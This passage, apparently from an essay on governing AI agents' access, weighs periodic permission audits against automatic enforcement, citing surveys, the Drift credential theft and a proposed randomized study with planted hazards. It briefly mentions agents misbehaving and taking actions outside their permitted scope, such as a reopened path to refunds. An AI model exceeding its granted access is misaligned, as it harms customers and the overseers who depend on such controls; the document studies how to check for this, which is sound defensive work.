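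Rarity, as well as fatigue, can make people miss a bad entry. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading a list of permissions is a different task, but the dangerous entries on it are usually rare too. An organisation could test its reviewers by adding a few harmless wrong entries to the list and counting how many they reject.

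The evidence that reviews remove unused access is mostly indirect. Delinea found that some organisations leave an AI tool's credentials active until an audit, so in those organisations the audit ends the access. Nudge Security found that the access an employee grants by clicking "allow" often lasts long after the employee stops using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole access of this kind from Drift, a sales chat tool, and used it to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. A review could have protected a company that had forgotten it was connected to Drift, but not one that was still using it.

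Even a mediocre review can therefore do some good. Suppose a company has 100 unused grants and each quarterly review removes half of those that remain. If no new ones appear, the company has about six after a year, whereas it would still have 100 if the reviewer approved everything.

### What does an audit cost?

Many organisations have few people to do the work. Syskit reports that half of its respondents govern Microsoft 365 with one or two people. ShareGate, which also sells Microsoft 365 tools, found that governance work had increased for over 70% of respondents since they enabled AI, according to Manchester Times' *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*.

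A what-if review, the quickest method described earlier, takes about an afternoon per agent. An organisation with seven agents, the median in Nudge Security's data, would spend three and a half days on each round. Quarterly reviews with three people attending would take 42 working days of staff time a year, not including the time needed to map accounts and test backups.

The cost of slower deployment is harder to estimate. AvePoint, another vendor, surveyed 750 leaders, and IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 86% had delayed deploying agents because of concerns about data security and governance. Some of those delays may have prevented incidents, but the survey doesn't separate them from delays that achieved nothing.

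People may also avoid a slow process. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, in which 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects. Of those, 91% also wanted more effective approval and monitoring. Delinea found that 76% of employees had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. An audit that delays every agent for six weeks could therefore leave an organisation with more unregistered agents. The shop could let an agent that only reads public product pages start after a short check, and save the full audit for agents that can make payments or delete or disclose data.

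Audits can also create false assurance. A superficial audit could raise an organisation's confidence without removing any hazards, and the organisation might then give its agents more to do. In AvePoint's survey, 72% of respondents who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to data had suffered such an incident in the past year, as had 62% of those who were "extremely confident". The lower figure for the second group suggests that confidence may be slightly informative, but not enough to rely on.

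### Would automatic enforcement make audits unnecessary?

An annual search for excess access looks out of date if software can check every action before it happens. An article in The Hacker News promoting Token Security, which sells such software, makes a version of this argument. It describes an inventory without enforcement as a static list that makes people feel in control when they aren't, and recommends rules that apply before, during and after an action. For example, a support agent could read old tickets but never export customer data in bulk, and a finance agent could write reports but never start a payment.

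This argument is persuasive for some of what audits do. If every credential expires when its task ends, a quarterly review will find far fewer forgotten ones to cancel. Like other technical limits, a rule enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and, as Zorz points out, it still holds when the agent misbehaves.

But stricter enforcement won't correct a rule that is wrong. A ban on bulk exports would not stop the support agent from sending one customer's address to a stranger. When the shop's storage move reopened the path to refunds, the rule on the agent's account was still working as written, and the auditors noticed the reopened path only because they repeated the test.

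Enforcement protects only the agents it covers, and Gravitee's respondents enforced a policy on an average of 51% of their agents. An audit is one way to find the rest, and The Hacker News also treats an inventory as the foundation for enforcement. Some of the rules it recommends depend on an agent's purpose, which is harder for software to determine reliably than whether an account name is on a list. An auditor would need to measure how many harmful actions such a rule lets through and how much ordinary work it blocks, since staff will ask for exceptions if it blocks too much.

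So the disagreement is mainly about which parts of the audit can be automated. Automatic expiry and blocking can take over much of the routine access review, but they don't find new combinations of tools or test whether the rules still fit the environment. The Illumio executive quoted by Zorz says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." A scheduled audit at least sets a date for considering those restrictions.

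### A study that could measure the effect

A company with 40 teams, each running its own agents, could measure the effect of audits by introducing them gradually. It would audit the teams in random order, eight after two months, another eight after four, and so on until month ten. Researchers would collect the same data from all 40 teams throughout the year. If a supplier released a new model in June, teams that had been audited and teams still waiting for an audit would get it at the same time, so comparing the two groups in the same month would separate the effect of the audits from the effect of the model.

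Before the study, a separate group would plant harmless hazards in every team's environment. One could be an account with permission to delete records in an empty table, and another a folder where any new file triggers a one-cent test payment. The auditors would know that such hazards existed but not where. The researchers would count how many the auditors found and how many each team had removed 60 days later. They would also count removals in teams still waiting for an audit, since some hazards disappear without one. The share of planted hazards that the auditors found would give a direct estimate of the chance of finding a hazard, which is an input to the formula for open hazards.

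The study would also need an outcome measure that the researchers fixed in advance, because an audit can find planted hazards without preventing harm. They could count actions outside an agent's permitted scope per 10,000 tool calls. All teams would need the same recording software from the first day, and the people classifying the actions shouldn't know which teams had been audited. Otherwise the audited teams might appear to get worse just because they had started looking for problems.

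Serious incidents would be too rare to serve as the main measure. If audits halved them, researchers making a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 73 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall of 9%, like the one in California, they would need about 3,500. If each of the 40 teams had one serious incident every two years, the company would have only 20 a year. The researchers could instead test every team each month with the same set of harmless attacks and ordinary mistakes, and count how many got through. Later work would have to check whether teams that do well on these tests also have fewer real incidents.

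The same study could test the argument about enforcement by giving a random half of the teams software that blocks forbidden actions, then checking whether audits still reduced failures in those teams. If they didn't, the case for replacing audits with such software would be much stronger.

Shared systems could make the audit seem less effective than it was. If the auditors corrected an account that ten teams used, any of those teams still waiting for an audit would become safer too. The company could reduce this problem by putting teams that share accounts in the same group. It would also have to repair any real hazard that could cause serious and irreversible harm as soon as somebody found it, even in a team whose audit was months away. That would shrink the measured effect further, but leaving customers exposed to preserve the comparison would be hard to justify.
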